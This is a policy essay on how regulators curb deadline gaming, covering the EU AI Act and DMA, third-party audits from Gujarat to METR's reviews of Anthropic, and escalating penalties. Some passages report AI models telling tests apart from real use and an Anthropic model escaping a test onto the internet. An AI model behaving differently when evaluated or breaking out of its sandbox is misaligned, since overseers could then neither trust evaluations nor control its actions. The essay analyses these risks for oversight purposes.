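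The final text appeared on 24 July 2026, nine days before the first high-risk duties were due. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* calls this "the very last minute". By then, companies that had prepared on time had spent money that companies betting on a delay had saved, which makes the next deadline less credible. Even Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and argues that the EU only gave itself more time.

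The AI Act already exempted older high-risk systems, and the Omnibus clarified that a company that lawfully sells one unit before the rules start can go on selling identical units without meeting them. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but the others have no end date. The exemption ends when the company significantly changes the design, so it can't keep the exemption by calling a new product an update. But this also gives companies a reason not to make significant changes that would make an old design safer.

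Frontier developers gained little from the Omnibus. It kept both the August 2025 start date for general-purpose models and the August 2027 date for older ones, according to the amended text reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

### What the Commission told Apple to do

The DMA requires Apple to let other companies' products work with the iPhone as well as Apple's own products do. In March 2025, after more than ten meetings and requests for monthly reports, the Commission issued two specification decisions on this duty. One covered features for connected devices such as watches and earbuds, and the other the process for developers to request access.

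The first decision set milestones. For notifications, Apple had to give developers a test version by the end of 2025 and finish the feature by 1 June 2026. It also had to report on its progress, and could ask for a waiver if it was unable to carry out a measure. The test version let watch makers prepare their products and gave the Commission a chance to notice a delay five months before the final date.

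In the second decision, the Commission would have preferred Apple to build the iPhone so that outside products could connect without their developers having to ask. Apple wanted developers to apply for each feature, and the Commission agreed on condition that the procedure was "fast, transparent and predictable". It required Apple to deal with developers in good faith and expected audits and a report with performance indicators.

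The European Commission wrote in its April 2026 review that formal requests had already led to new apps, including some that can sound an alarm or send an emergency text while the phone is switched off. Access for watches and earbuds was still to come. The Commission was judging its own work, but users can check these features themselves.

The two decisions left Apple less room than the order on links a month later, which set no figure for Apple's fee. But they came late, and the final date for notifications fell almost 27 months after Apple's duties began. A company that expects such extra time has a reason to wait for its own decision from the Commission. The Commission could avoid this by setting milestones for the hardest duties when it designates a gatekeeper.

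A specification decision also binds only one company, though other companies will read it closely. In January 2026 the Commission opened two more proceedings against Google, one on rival AI services' access to Android and one on the sharing of search data. Both were still open in April.

### Guidance before the deadline

Japan's Fair Trade Commission published early guidelines on the country's smartphone law in July 2025. They apply to every company at once, and no company can use the excuse that nobody explained the rule. But a regulator has to write early guidelines when it knows least about the products. Japan's example shows that a regulator can give guidance in time, but not that companies then comply better.

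The EU did worse with frontier developers. The Commission published its guidelines on who must comply 15 days before the duties began, even later than the code of practice. A developer that was not ready when the duties began on 2 August 2025 therefore had a reasonable excuse, and a regulator that wants to punish deadline gaming should avoid giving developers one.

### Who has to prove compliance

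A duty to prove compliance achieves little unless there are consequences for failing to provide the proof. Gatekeepers must demonstrate that they comply with the DMA, yet the Commission needed 13 months to build its case against Apple's terms for links.

The AI Act handles one part of this better. A developer whose model passes the computing threshold may argue that the model carries no systemic risk, but must supply the evidence. The duties still apply while the Commission considers the argument, so the developer gains no time by making it. The guidelines also rule out the argument that a model is exempt because the developer has added safeguards.

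Developers that did not sign the code, such as Meta, face a milder version. The Commission expects them to explain how their own measures comply with the Act, for instance by comparing those measures with the code point by point, and warns that they may receive more requests for information.

No developer can prove that a model is safe in every possible use, so the burden of proof placed on developers has to be narrower. A law could require a developer to show that it ran certain tests and what the results were. For fines, it is fairer to leave it to the authority to prove a breach.

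### Steps or results

A rule can prescribe steps, such as showing users a list of browsers, or results, such as how many people must switch. Steps are easier to check, but a company can take them in a way that achieves little. It is harder to fake results, although they also depend on factors other than compliance. For example, when comparison services lost visitors under Google's auction, Google could attribute the loss to Amazon.

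Feasey and colleagues suggest a way to combine the two. A gatekeeper that wants guidance on a proposed measure would first have to show how the measure performed in trials. For browser choice screens, the Commission could have asked everyone involved to agree on a test in which different users see different versions. The gatekeeper or a third party would then have run the test before launch, instead of the gatekeeper revising the screen several times in public.

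The most important goal in AI safety is to prevent a catastrophe, but a regulator cannot wait to see whether one happens. It can instead measure earlier signs of risk, such as how often a model still helps with a dangerous task after the developer has added safeguards. Developers could train a model to pass a test they know in advance, so some tests would have to stay secret.

The Omnibus includes a rule of this type. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned systems that make realistic intimate images of people without their consent. If a system was not built for this but could foreseeably do it, the provider needs "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The preamble requires these safeguards to match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce them. It mentions data cleaning and output filters as options but requires neither. The word "sufficiently"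 will cause disputes, but a provider cannot win them just by showing that it installed a filter.

### Notice before a change

The DMA lets gatekeepers change how they comply without warning, although another EU law already requires many platforms to give businesses at least 15 days' notice of new terms. Feasey and colleagues want gatekeepers to announce changes well in advance and to keep their compliance reports up to date all year. They expect the benefits to outweigh the delays this would cause to some changes.

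Advance notice would matter even more under SB 53, which lets a developer change its safety framework and publish the new version up to 30 days later. If developers had to publish changes 30 days before they took effect, they could not quietly relax a limit that a new model was about to cross. The law could still let them tighten a framework immediately.

### Rules that go out of date

Detailed rules age quickly in a field where new models appear every few months. Even choosing a numerical threshold is difficult. The Commission first proposed 10^22 operations as the indicator of a general-purpose model, then settled on 10^23 a few months later after deciding that its first examples were unrepresentative.

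It could correct the figure easily because the figure was in guidelines. The AI Act also lets the Commission adjust the 10^25 threshold without a new law, and it defines the riskiest models by comparison with the most advanced ones, so the standard rises as models improve. This suggests putting the duty, its date and the burden of proof in the law, and the tests and thresholds in documents that a regulator can revise. A regulator that can easily update a rule can also easily weaken it, so it should have to give notice of changes and publish its reasons.

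The EU has not yet taken the second step for frontier models. Only official European standards give a developer a legal presumption that it complies. The code of practice does not, although *Frontier AI Auditing* describes it as doing so. As of October 2026 the Commission had not asked for standards on general-purpose models, so the most detailed safety rules for frontier developers in Europe were still in a code they could decline to sign.

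## Would requiring verified compliance help?

Microsoft assured the Commission that its browser choice screen was reaching everyone who should see it, and the Commission took seven months to learn that it was not. Under verified compliance, the Commission would not have accepted Microsoft's statement until an independent party had tested it.

Verification can work, but much depends on who hires the auditor. In an experiment in India, auditors made far fewer false reports when the factories they inspected could not choose or pay them, and those factories then polluted less. Auditors hired by Facebook approved its privacy controls for a period in which the company learned that a political consultancy had obtained its users' data.

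### From a claim to a result

The imaginary marketplace that must let sellers move their customer records to a rival site would first make a testable claim, such as "Any seller can download a complete customer file within an hour, and the three largest rival sites can load it." "We comply with the export duty" is too vague to test.

The regulator then picks a checker at random from an approved list and pays it from a fund that all marketplaces pay into. The checker opens seller accounts without telling the marketplace which accounts are the checker's, tries the export, and reads the engineers' list of known faults. It sends everything it finds to the regulator and publishes a version without trade secrets. If the export fails, the marketplace has not met its duty, and any penalty runs from the original deadline.

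A company can weaken the check at any of these points. If the marketplace can write its own claim, it will promise only a download button and pass. A checker that hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, and one that sees only a demonstration will miss faults that appear in daily use. If failure leads only to a recommendation, the marketplace may find it cheaper to ignore the result.

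Verified compliance is attractive mainly because companies would no longer gain from delay. A gatekeeper's claim to comply with the DMA stands until the Commission disproves it, which took 13 months for Apple's terms on links. If a claim has no effect until it passes a check, the company wants the check done quickly. The law would also have to limit how long the checker may take, since it would be unfair to fine a company because the checker has a backlog.

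### The factories of Gujarat

The best evidence on how to hire auditors comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state required heavily polluting factories to commission a yearly environmental audit, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement on 473 factories over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

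The economists left about half of the factories under the old system. For the other half they changed four things:

- The regulator assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers went back and repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit, which suggests that auditors were making up figures rather than just measuring badly. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied.

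The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the factories' readings normally vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories. Gujarat had not changed its pollution limits or penalties, so owners most likely cut pollution because they expected honest readings to get them in trouble with the regulator.

This evidence is unusually strong because chance decided which factories got the new system. But three of the four changes were introduced together, so the effect of random assignment can't be separated from the effects of the fixed fee and the repeat measurements. A duty to reduce catastrophic risk also lacks the numerical limit that let a second engineer check the same chimney, so two honest checkers might disagree about whether a developer has done enough.

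More checking does little if it is aimed at the wrong targets. In a related experiment, the same four economists had Gujarat's regulator double its own inspections of some factories, choosing the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than inspectors found using their own judgement, and the regulator usually punished only extreme polluters. It is therefore better to use random selection to decide who does the checking than to decide what gets checked.

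### Checkers whom the platform hires

Large platforms have had outside checkers for more than a decade, mostly on terms closer to those of Gujarat's old system. In 2012 Facebook settled charges by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that it had deceived users about their privacy. The settlement required an independent assessor to examine its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. Facebook selected and paid the accounting firm PwC, with the FTC's approval.

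PwC concluded that Facebook's controls had worked well enough to give reasonable assurance of privacy in the two years to February 2017. During that period, in December 2015, Facebook learned that an app developer had passed Facebook users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected.

PwC could have reached this result honestly. Its main question was whether the controls that Facebook had described were in place and running, and an assessor can answer that largely from what managers say. When the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019, it also required the assessor to gather and test its own evidence, barred it from relying primarily on managers' assurances, and gave itself the power to have the assessor removed. The FTC had evidently concluded that the earlier assessments relied too heavily on what managers said.

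The EU's Digital Services Act, which governs how platforms deal with illegal content and wider social risks, has stricter rules on independence. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must be audited every year. They still choose and pay the auditor, but the auditor cannot have sold them other services in the previous year, cannot stay for more than ten years and cannot accept a fee that depends on the result. The auditor gives an opinion on whether the platform has met each duty. If any opinion is negative, the platform has a month to adopt the recommended measures or explain why it will not.

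The first of these audits, published in late 2024, included negative opinions on some duties, so the auditors were willing to criticise their clients. They had more trouble deciding what to measure, because the Act requires platforms to reduce risks "reasonably" without specifying how much is enough. Auditors had to start from benchmarks that the platforms supplied. Even after a negative opinion, the Commission has to open its own case to establish a breach, which brings back the delay that an audit might have avoided.

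### Tests that a company can recognise

Volkswagen passed emissions tests for years while breaking the rules. American regulators tested diesel cars on rollers in a laboratory, using a driving pattern that manufacturers knew in advance. Volkswagen wrote software that recognised the test from signs such as the speed pattern and the position of the steering wheel. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and turned them down on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

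This came to light through road tests, not the regulators' own laboratory tests. In a study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, researchers at West Virginia University fitted a few cars with portable equipment and drove them on ordinary roads. They published the odd results in 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulator continued testing and still found high emissions. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after officials had refused to approve the next year's models for sale. About 11 million cars worldwide contained the software used to cheat.

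This problem also affects AI developers, because a model may behave differently in a test even if nobody at the company planned it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. A developer acting in good faith could therefore pass an evaluation with a model that is less safe than it appeared.

Secret and varied tests would help, but the West Virginia researchers succeeded mainly because they measured normal driving. The closest equivalent for AI is to read records of what models do in ordinary work, including work within the developer's own company. Evaluators need much deeper access to do this than to run a set of test questions.

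### A committee with access to Google's code

An American court recently gave outside experts that kind of access to a large platform. In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. His remedy requires Google to share parts of its search index and some user data with competitors. This would be hard for a court to supervise without help, so he ordered a technical committee to assist the government plaintiffs with enforcement, according to a Department of Justice filing.

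The judge approved the first three members in January 2026, on a motion from the plaintiffs that Google did not oppose, according to MLex's *US judge signs off on committee overseeing Google search monopolization remedies* (2026). Those three selected two more, a Yale professor and a technology executive. Courthouse News' *Judge approves final members to committee crafting remedies to Google search monopoly* describes two competing tasks for the committee, which must make sure that Google shares the data and screen the companies that receive it to prevent leaks.

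Members of the technical committee cannot have worked for Google or its rivals within a set period, and they can see Google's source code and algorithms under confidentiality rules, PYMNTS reports. This combines independence with access better than anything in the Facebook order. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre on technology policy, thought designing the committee was hard enough to need a blueprint, which it published as *Designing the Technical Committee* (2026).

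It is too early to know whether the committee will make Google comply sooner. Both sides have appealed, and LegalTech Monitor (2026) notes that the committee is working while the appeals court reviews the judgment. Microsoft's 2002 settlement with the US government created a similar committee, whose record is more encouraging about detecting problems than about speeding up compliance. It found so many errors in the technical documents Microsoft owed its competitors that the judge extended part of the settlement, and the oversight lasted until 2011.

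### What AI laws ask of outside checkers

No AI law in force in Europe or California makes a frontier developer pass an independent audit. The EU's code of practice comes closest. Its signatories must get qualified outside evaluators, whom they choose themselves, to test a model for systemic risks. They may skip this if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched early and found nobody suitable, for example after keeping a public call open for 20 working days.

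The Commission's power to evaluate models under the AI Act is stronger. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to a model, including its source code. These experts would not depend on the developer for their next contract, so this power is closer to the Gujarat experiment than the code is. But the Commission uses it case by case, and the model can stay on sale in the meantime.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how they use outside evaluators, both in their safety frameworks and with each new model, but it doesn't require them to use any. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows the same approach. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to implement and publish safety frameworks. A published framework gives an auditor something to check, but neither state requires anyone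 to check it.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said in an interview quoted by The Decoder that AI companies "kind of write their own rules". He left OpenAI in 2024 and founded AVERI, an institute that campaigns for independent audits.

### What METR could and could not check

METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic, which the company agreed to voluntarily, are the best public example of how outside checks of a frontier developer work in practice. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the people using it, and Anthropic let the reviewers read an unredacted copy.

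Two months later METR (2026) published a more critical review, about the risk that the same model could automate research and development. Anthropic had argued, partly from a staff survey, that the risk of a catastrophe was very low. The reviewers found the survey too small and too coarse to prove much, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". They agreed that the risk was very low because of evidence from outside the report, such as METR's own tests, but would probably have disagreed if they had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone.

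Anthropic would have passed a check that covered only whether it had surveyed its staff. The reviewers found the problem by going back to the survey answers and checking whether they supported the conclusion.

Anthropic set the terms of access, which were sometimes narrow. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or stopped its publication but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough, but called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

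Anthropic gave METR more access for its next review. Between August and October, METR staff spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They saw internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, but Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that they did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. METR took no payment for the work apart from free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

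METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. But their agreement let METR reveal that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence.

The private documents mattered because Anthropic's public statement, though defensible, gave a more comfortable impression than the full text. The public version of its August report described AI's boost to its research as significant but smaller than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version also called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section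 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold.

Preparing for an outside check can itself reveal problems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic found its fourth case of a model escaping from a test. Staff collecting records for METR in August came across a set that the first search had missed. Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million records.

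The same incidents also show that outside evaluators' work needs checking, since they handle dangerous models too. All four happened in tests that one of Anthropic's evaluation partners had built, and a faulty setup had connected the models to the open internet.

| Scheme | Who chooses the checker | What the checker can use | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's old audits | The factory | Its own measurements | Possible penalties from the regulator |
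| The Gujarat experiment | The regulator, at random | Its own measurements, some of which engineers repeat | The same possible penalties |
| Facebook's 2012 order | Facebook, with the FTC's approval | Documents, tests and managers' statements | The FTC may take action |
| Digital Services Act audits | The platform | Data, staff and premises | A response within a month, and perhaps a Commission case |
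| Google Search committee | The plaintiffs and the first three members, with the judge's approval | Source code and algorithms | The plaintiffs can go back to the judge |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | Whatever Anthropic agrees to share | Public criticism |

METR's reviews were more thorough than their place at the bottom of the table might suggest. But they needed a developer willing to be criticised, and a company that expected a bad result could decline. Several developers have been willing so far. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside frontier companies, which METR describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

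### Proposals for regular audits

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and 47 co-authors, proposes regular audits with four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. An audit at the lowest level examines particular systems for a limited time. The highest level involves continuous checks designed to work even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditor. Without a stated level, "independent experts reviewed this model" could describe either kind of audit.

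In the conversation *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors*, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed the case for auditing the organisation that builds AI as well as its individual models. This suits frontier developers, since the Hugging Face hack involved an unreleased model and weak security around a test, and an audit of a finished product would have come too late to catch either.

The White House has taken a small step toward verified compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with it in September, and in early December they agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract on the last day that covers only one harmless question.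 The companies also aim to have independent board committees review compliance by the end of January, which could make such a narrow contract harder to defend internally.

In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026), Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and other groups called for audits to be "both mandatory and conducted independently", with the government setting the standards.

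By December, members of Congress had put forward three bills that would go some way towards this. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have someone other than the developer evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

- Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent verification organisations but sets no binding federal safety standards.
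- Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on such organisations, and a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test models before the developer used them internally as well as before release, against standards that the government sets.

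Of the three bills, the SAFE AI Act best applies the lessons of Gujarat and Volkswagen. The developer would not choose the evaluators or decide when they look, and the evaluators could observe models in operation. But most of the Act's measures would start only after 18 months. FRONTIER's verifiers might have little to verify compliance against, a problem auditors also had under the Digital Services Act. None of the three bills is law, and only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor.

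Supporters of private verification expect competition to keep its quality high. In a statement on an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, reproduced by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom called for a "competitive market of independent verifiers" who answer for real-world outcomes. Gujarat's auditors also competed for customers, but those customers wanted low readings. Competition could still work if verifiers competed to join an approved list and the regulator assigned them to developers.

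### Are there enough checkers?

A mandatory audit achieves little if no competent auditor is available, and proposals for private assessment assume an industry that hardly exists yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a requirement to pass an assessment before release is only as strong as the capacity of CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI. It adds that with roughly five frontier developers, government-run assessments might be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing.

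Verifying compliance would not take many people. METR's study of research at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or roughly 28 person-weeks. If checkers examined four questions of similar scope twice a year at each of five developers, they would need about 1,100 person-weeks a year, or about 24 full-time staff. That is probably too low, because METR had limited access and a full audit would also cover security. But even five times as many people, about 120, would be a small staff for a regulator.

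Money is a smaller obstacle than staffing, since METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It is hard to find people who understand frontier models well and don't work for, or hope to work for, the companies that build them. A rule like the one for Google's committee, which bars recent employees, would shrink an already small group. A regulator might have to accept former employees but keep them away from their old company.

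A shortage of evaluators should at least not be an excuse, as it can be under the EU's code. If a regulator kept a list of evaluators and assigned them to developers, a developer could not benefit from searching badly for one.

### Friendly auditors and trade secrets

Paying checkers from a common fund removes the financial pressure to please developers, but checkers may still depend on developers for access. METR takes no money from Anthropic for its reviews, yet it needs Anthropic's permission to do them, and a harsh reviewer might not be invited back. METR has still criticised Anthropic sharply, but it would be unwise to expect that of every checker. A legal right of access would make checkers' independence rely less on their character. Giving evaluators a corporate owner separate from developers would not help if they still needed an invitation.

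Another safeguard, based on the repeated measurements in Gujarat, would be to have a second team redo a random tenth of each AI audit from the same records. An auditor who expects this has a reason to be accurate even if the second team never finds a mistake.

Developers have good reason to worry about secrecy, because details of how Anthropic speeds up its research could help competitors, some of which may be less careful. Thieves also target checkers. On its website, METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, but METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

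None of this justifies keeping evidence from the regulator. Google's committee can read source code under confidentiality rules, and an AI auditor could likewise give officials the full report and publish a shorter one. The auditor, not the developer, should make the final decision on whether the shorter version is misleading because, as Brinsa's comparison of Anthropic's two reports shows, a true sentence can still mislead readers.

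### Box-ticking and slower releases

Checks can become the cosmetic compliance that Krawiec described. Facebook had an assessor, a privacy programme and a favourable report, and none of them prevented the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Audits are most likely to become cosmetic when auditors check whether a procedure exists. An auditor of an AI developer should instead pick a few decisions, such as the release of one model, and check whether the evidence managers had at the time supported each decision.

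Some box-ticking is still useful. Noticing that Microsoft's choice screen was missing did not require deep judgement. A simple check of whether a developer ran the tests it promised would settle part of a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, but not the disagreement about what the framework's wording required.

Slower releases are the most serious cost for developers. If METR's eleven-week study had been a condition of releasing a model that earns $10 million a day, the delay would have cost $770 million. A developer facing that loss would press for a shallower audit, and might be right that some of the wait was unnecessary.

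Auditors could avoid much of this delay by working with the developer all year. They would already know its security, staff and testing methods when a new model was ready, and would need to examine only what had changed. Anthropic's promise to give evaluators desks and badges makes this practical. Auditors would have to rotate, because people who share an office for years tend to become friends. The Digital Services Act allows ten years with one platform, which is far too long for a field where a model can be obsolete within a year.

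## Do escalating penalties change behaviour?

An audit can show that a company is still breaking a rule, but the company may continue as long as each extra day is profitable. A one-off fine does little to change that. Suppose the imaginary marketplace earns €1 million a day by withholding its export tool, and the regulator fines it €200 million on day 300. On day 301 the marketplace earns another €1 million, and the fine stays the same. To penalise that day, the regulator has to open a second case, which may take another year.

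A periodic penalty payment would charge the marketplace for day 301 and each day after it until it complied. The marketplace earns €1 million a day by withholding the tool, so if the regulator orders its release and charges €1.5 million for each day of delay, the company loses €500,000 a day. At a rate of €400,000, it could pay the penalty and still keep €600,000 a day, so the penalty would work like a licence fee for withholding the tool.

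In the break-even model, the rate therefore has to exceed the daily gain, which the regulator rarely knows. It can instead raise the rate over time. A penalty that starts at €400,000 a day and doubles every 30 days reaches €1.6 million a day on day 61. The marketplace might still wait out the first 60 days, so a regulator that suspects a large gain should start with a high rate.

### Apple and the Dutch dating apps

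In August 2021 the Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM) ordered Apple to change three conditions for dating apps in the Dutch App Store. Apple required the apps to use its payment system, barred them from mentioning other ways to pay, and charged a commission of up to 30%. That December a judge suspended the part of the order about the commission and upheld the rest. If Apple did not comply, it would owe ACM €5 million a week, up to €50 million.

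Apple announced changes on 15 January 2022, but ACM objected that dating apps could at first only express "interest" in using another payment system, and that they apparently had to choose between such a system and a link to an outside one. Taylor Wessing's *Apple fails to satisfy requirements set by ACM* (2022) reports that Apple then owed the first €5 million in penalties. In February ACM rejected another condition, which would have required developers to build a new app. It accepted Apple's terms in June, according to its *Apple changes unfair conditions, allows alternative payments methods in dating apps*, after the penalties had reached the full €50 million.

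The timing does not fit the simple theory well. The first payment fell due around 24 January, so the tenth and last would have fallen due around 28 March, the day ACM announced that it was assessing an improved proposal. Apple moved just as further weeks of non-compliance were about to stop adding to the penalty. It may have expected a new order with a higher rate, since ACM later said that Apple's compliance had made a new order unnecessary.

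Dutch dating apps almost certainly earned Apple less than €5 million a week, since on the estimates used earlier, all apps across the EU earned it about €34 million a week in 2024. Apple probably paid the penalty because it feared having to make the same concession elsewhere. A regulator that sets its penalty rate by local income will not account for that risk.

Apple also kept its commission, the condition that mattered most to its income. In June 2025 a Rotterdam court confirmed almost all of the 2021 decision, ruled that Apple would not get its €50 million back, and lifted the suspension of the part of the decision that covered the commission. Apple then had six weeks to comply or risk another €5 million a week, according to ACM. But ACM held off while Apple negotiated with the European Commission, and in March 2026 it postponed enforcement until six weeks after the highest Dutch administrative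 court rules on Apple's appeal.

### Microsoft's two bills

In March 2004 the Commission fined Microsoft €497 million and ordered it to give competitors the technical documentation needed to make their server software work with Windows. If Microsoft disobeyed, the Commission could impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. Out-Law's *Microsoft told to comply with Commission ruling 'urgently'* put this at around $5 million a day in 2005 and described the Commission as reluctant to use the power.

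The European Commission used the power in July 2006, fining Microsoft €280.5 million for the roughly six months to 20 June, or about €1.5 million a day. IP-Watch's *European Commission fines Microsoft €280.5 million in antitrust case* (2006) reports that this was the first such penalty in EU history. Neelie Kroes, then the competition commissioner, said she hoped it would be the last.

In February 2008 the European Commission fined Microsoft another €899 million because the company had charged unreasonable prices for the documentation. The fine covered 488 days up to 21 October 2007, averaging €1.84 million a day. A court later cut it to €860 million. King & Wood Mallesons report that after the 2008 penalty Microsoft met all the requirements of the 2004 decision and made the information available free of charge.

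This is the best result of any of the cases, but the changes of October 2007 came about 43 months after the original order. The penalties were also not the only pressure on Microsoft, which had lost its main court appeal a month earlier. The Commission calculated the penalties by the day but billed them in arrears. Agence Europe's *Commission imposes penalty payments on Microsoft* recounts three warnings to the company, but the Commission set the second total four months after the breach had ended, so Microsoft had to guess what each day of delay was costing.

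### Norway's daily fine on Meta

On 14 July 2023 Norway's data protection authority temporarily banned Meta from using personal data for behavioural advertising in Norway without a valid legal ground. When Meta did not comply, the authority fined it 1 million kroner (about $98,500) a day from 14 August to 3 November. ITPro's *Meta faces $100,000 daily fine for harvesting user data to power ads* put the maximum total at 81 million kroner, or about $8 million.

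An Oslo court upheld the daily fine in September, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Norway*, but Meta let it accrue for almost its full term before introducing pay-or-consent in November. The fine probably had little to do with this change, because two weeks before the first payment was due, Meta had already announced that it would switch to consent. Norway had more effect by asking the European Data Protection Board to act. On 27 October the Board instructed Ireland to ban the practice across the European Economic Area, and Ireland did so on 10 November (EDPB, 2023).

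Meta appealed, and in June 2024 Norway's privacy appeals board cancelled the fine, ruling that the law allowed daily fines only in cases that did not cross borders. The board would have expected lawmakers to say so if they had meant to allow daily fines in urgent international cases, according to Personvernnemnda's *Årsmelding 2024* (2025). It also awarded Meta's Irish and Norwegian companies about 1.9 million kroner each for legal costs, a total of nearly four times the daily fine.

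### The French cookie orders

France's data protection authority, CNIL, could act against Google and Facebook over cookies without waiting for Ireland's regulator because it relied on a separate French law. In December 2020 it fined Google €100 million and ordered it to explain on google.fr what its cookies were for and how to refuse them. Google had three months to comply before it would owe €100,000 a day. It met the deadline, but complaints that cookies were hard to refuse led to a second case, described in CNIL's *Deliberation of the restricted committee No. SAN-2021-023 of 31 December 2021* (2021).

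Reed Smith's *Cookie fines in France in January 2022* reports that Google users could accept cookies with one click but needed five to refuse them, and that Facebook users needed three actions to refuse. CNIL fined Google another €150 million and Facebook €60 million. It again gave them three months to fix the problem, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day they were late, according to DLA Piper's *France cookies new record sanctions for tech giants* (2022).

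Google said in April 2022 that it had "completely overhauled" its approach. In July CNIL confirmed that Facebook had complied by adding a button labelled "only allow essential cookies", according to Arab News' *France closes ‘cookies’ case against Facebook* (2022). CNIL closed Google's case a year later because Google had added a similar button. CNIL did not rule on whether either company's consent window met the law's other requirements, and there is no sign that either company paid a daily penalty.

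The €100,000 daily rate alone cannot explain this. Google could have ignored the second order for more than four years before the payments matched the fine it had just received. But CNIL had apparently based its fines on what it estimated Google and Facebook earned from users who would otherwise have refused, so both companies could expect another large fine if they resisted. The order was also easy to carry out and check.

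Smaller daily penalties also worked. Microsoft faced €60,000 a day over cookies on its search site Bing, and CNIL closed the order within five months, according to its *Closure of the injunction issued against MICROSOFT IRELAND OPERATIONS LIMITED* (2023). The French games company Voodoo faced €20,000 a day and met its deadline too, according to CNIL's *Mobile games*.

### How much four cases can show

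| Case | Sum | Ceiling | Time until change | Quality of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, Netherlands | €5 million a week, €50 million in total | €50 million | 138 days from the first payment to ACM's acceptance | Two conditions changed, commission left in place |
| Microsoft, EU | About €1.5 million a day, then €1.84 million; €1.14 billion in total after appeal | 5% of daily turnover | About 675 days from the start of the first penalty period | Full compliance, later free of charge |
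| Meta, Norway | 1 million kroner a day, later cancelled | About 81 million kroner | About 80 days | Pay-or-consent, which the Commission later found in breach of the DMA |
| Google, France (second order) | €100,000 a day threatened | None reported | Under four months from the decision | A refusal button, with wider questions left open |
| Facebook, France | €100,000 a day threatened | None reported | At most 209 days from the decision | A refusal button, with wider questions left open |

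Larger penalties did not produce faster change in these cases. The French threat was tiny and worked within months, while Microsoft held out for almost two years at a far higher rate. But regulators tend to set high rates for companies that resist, so this doesn't show that high rates cause resistance. The duties were also very different, since adding a button costs less than giving competitors access to Windows and leaves less to argue about.

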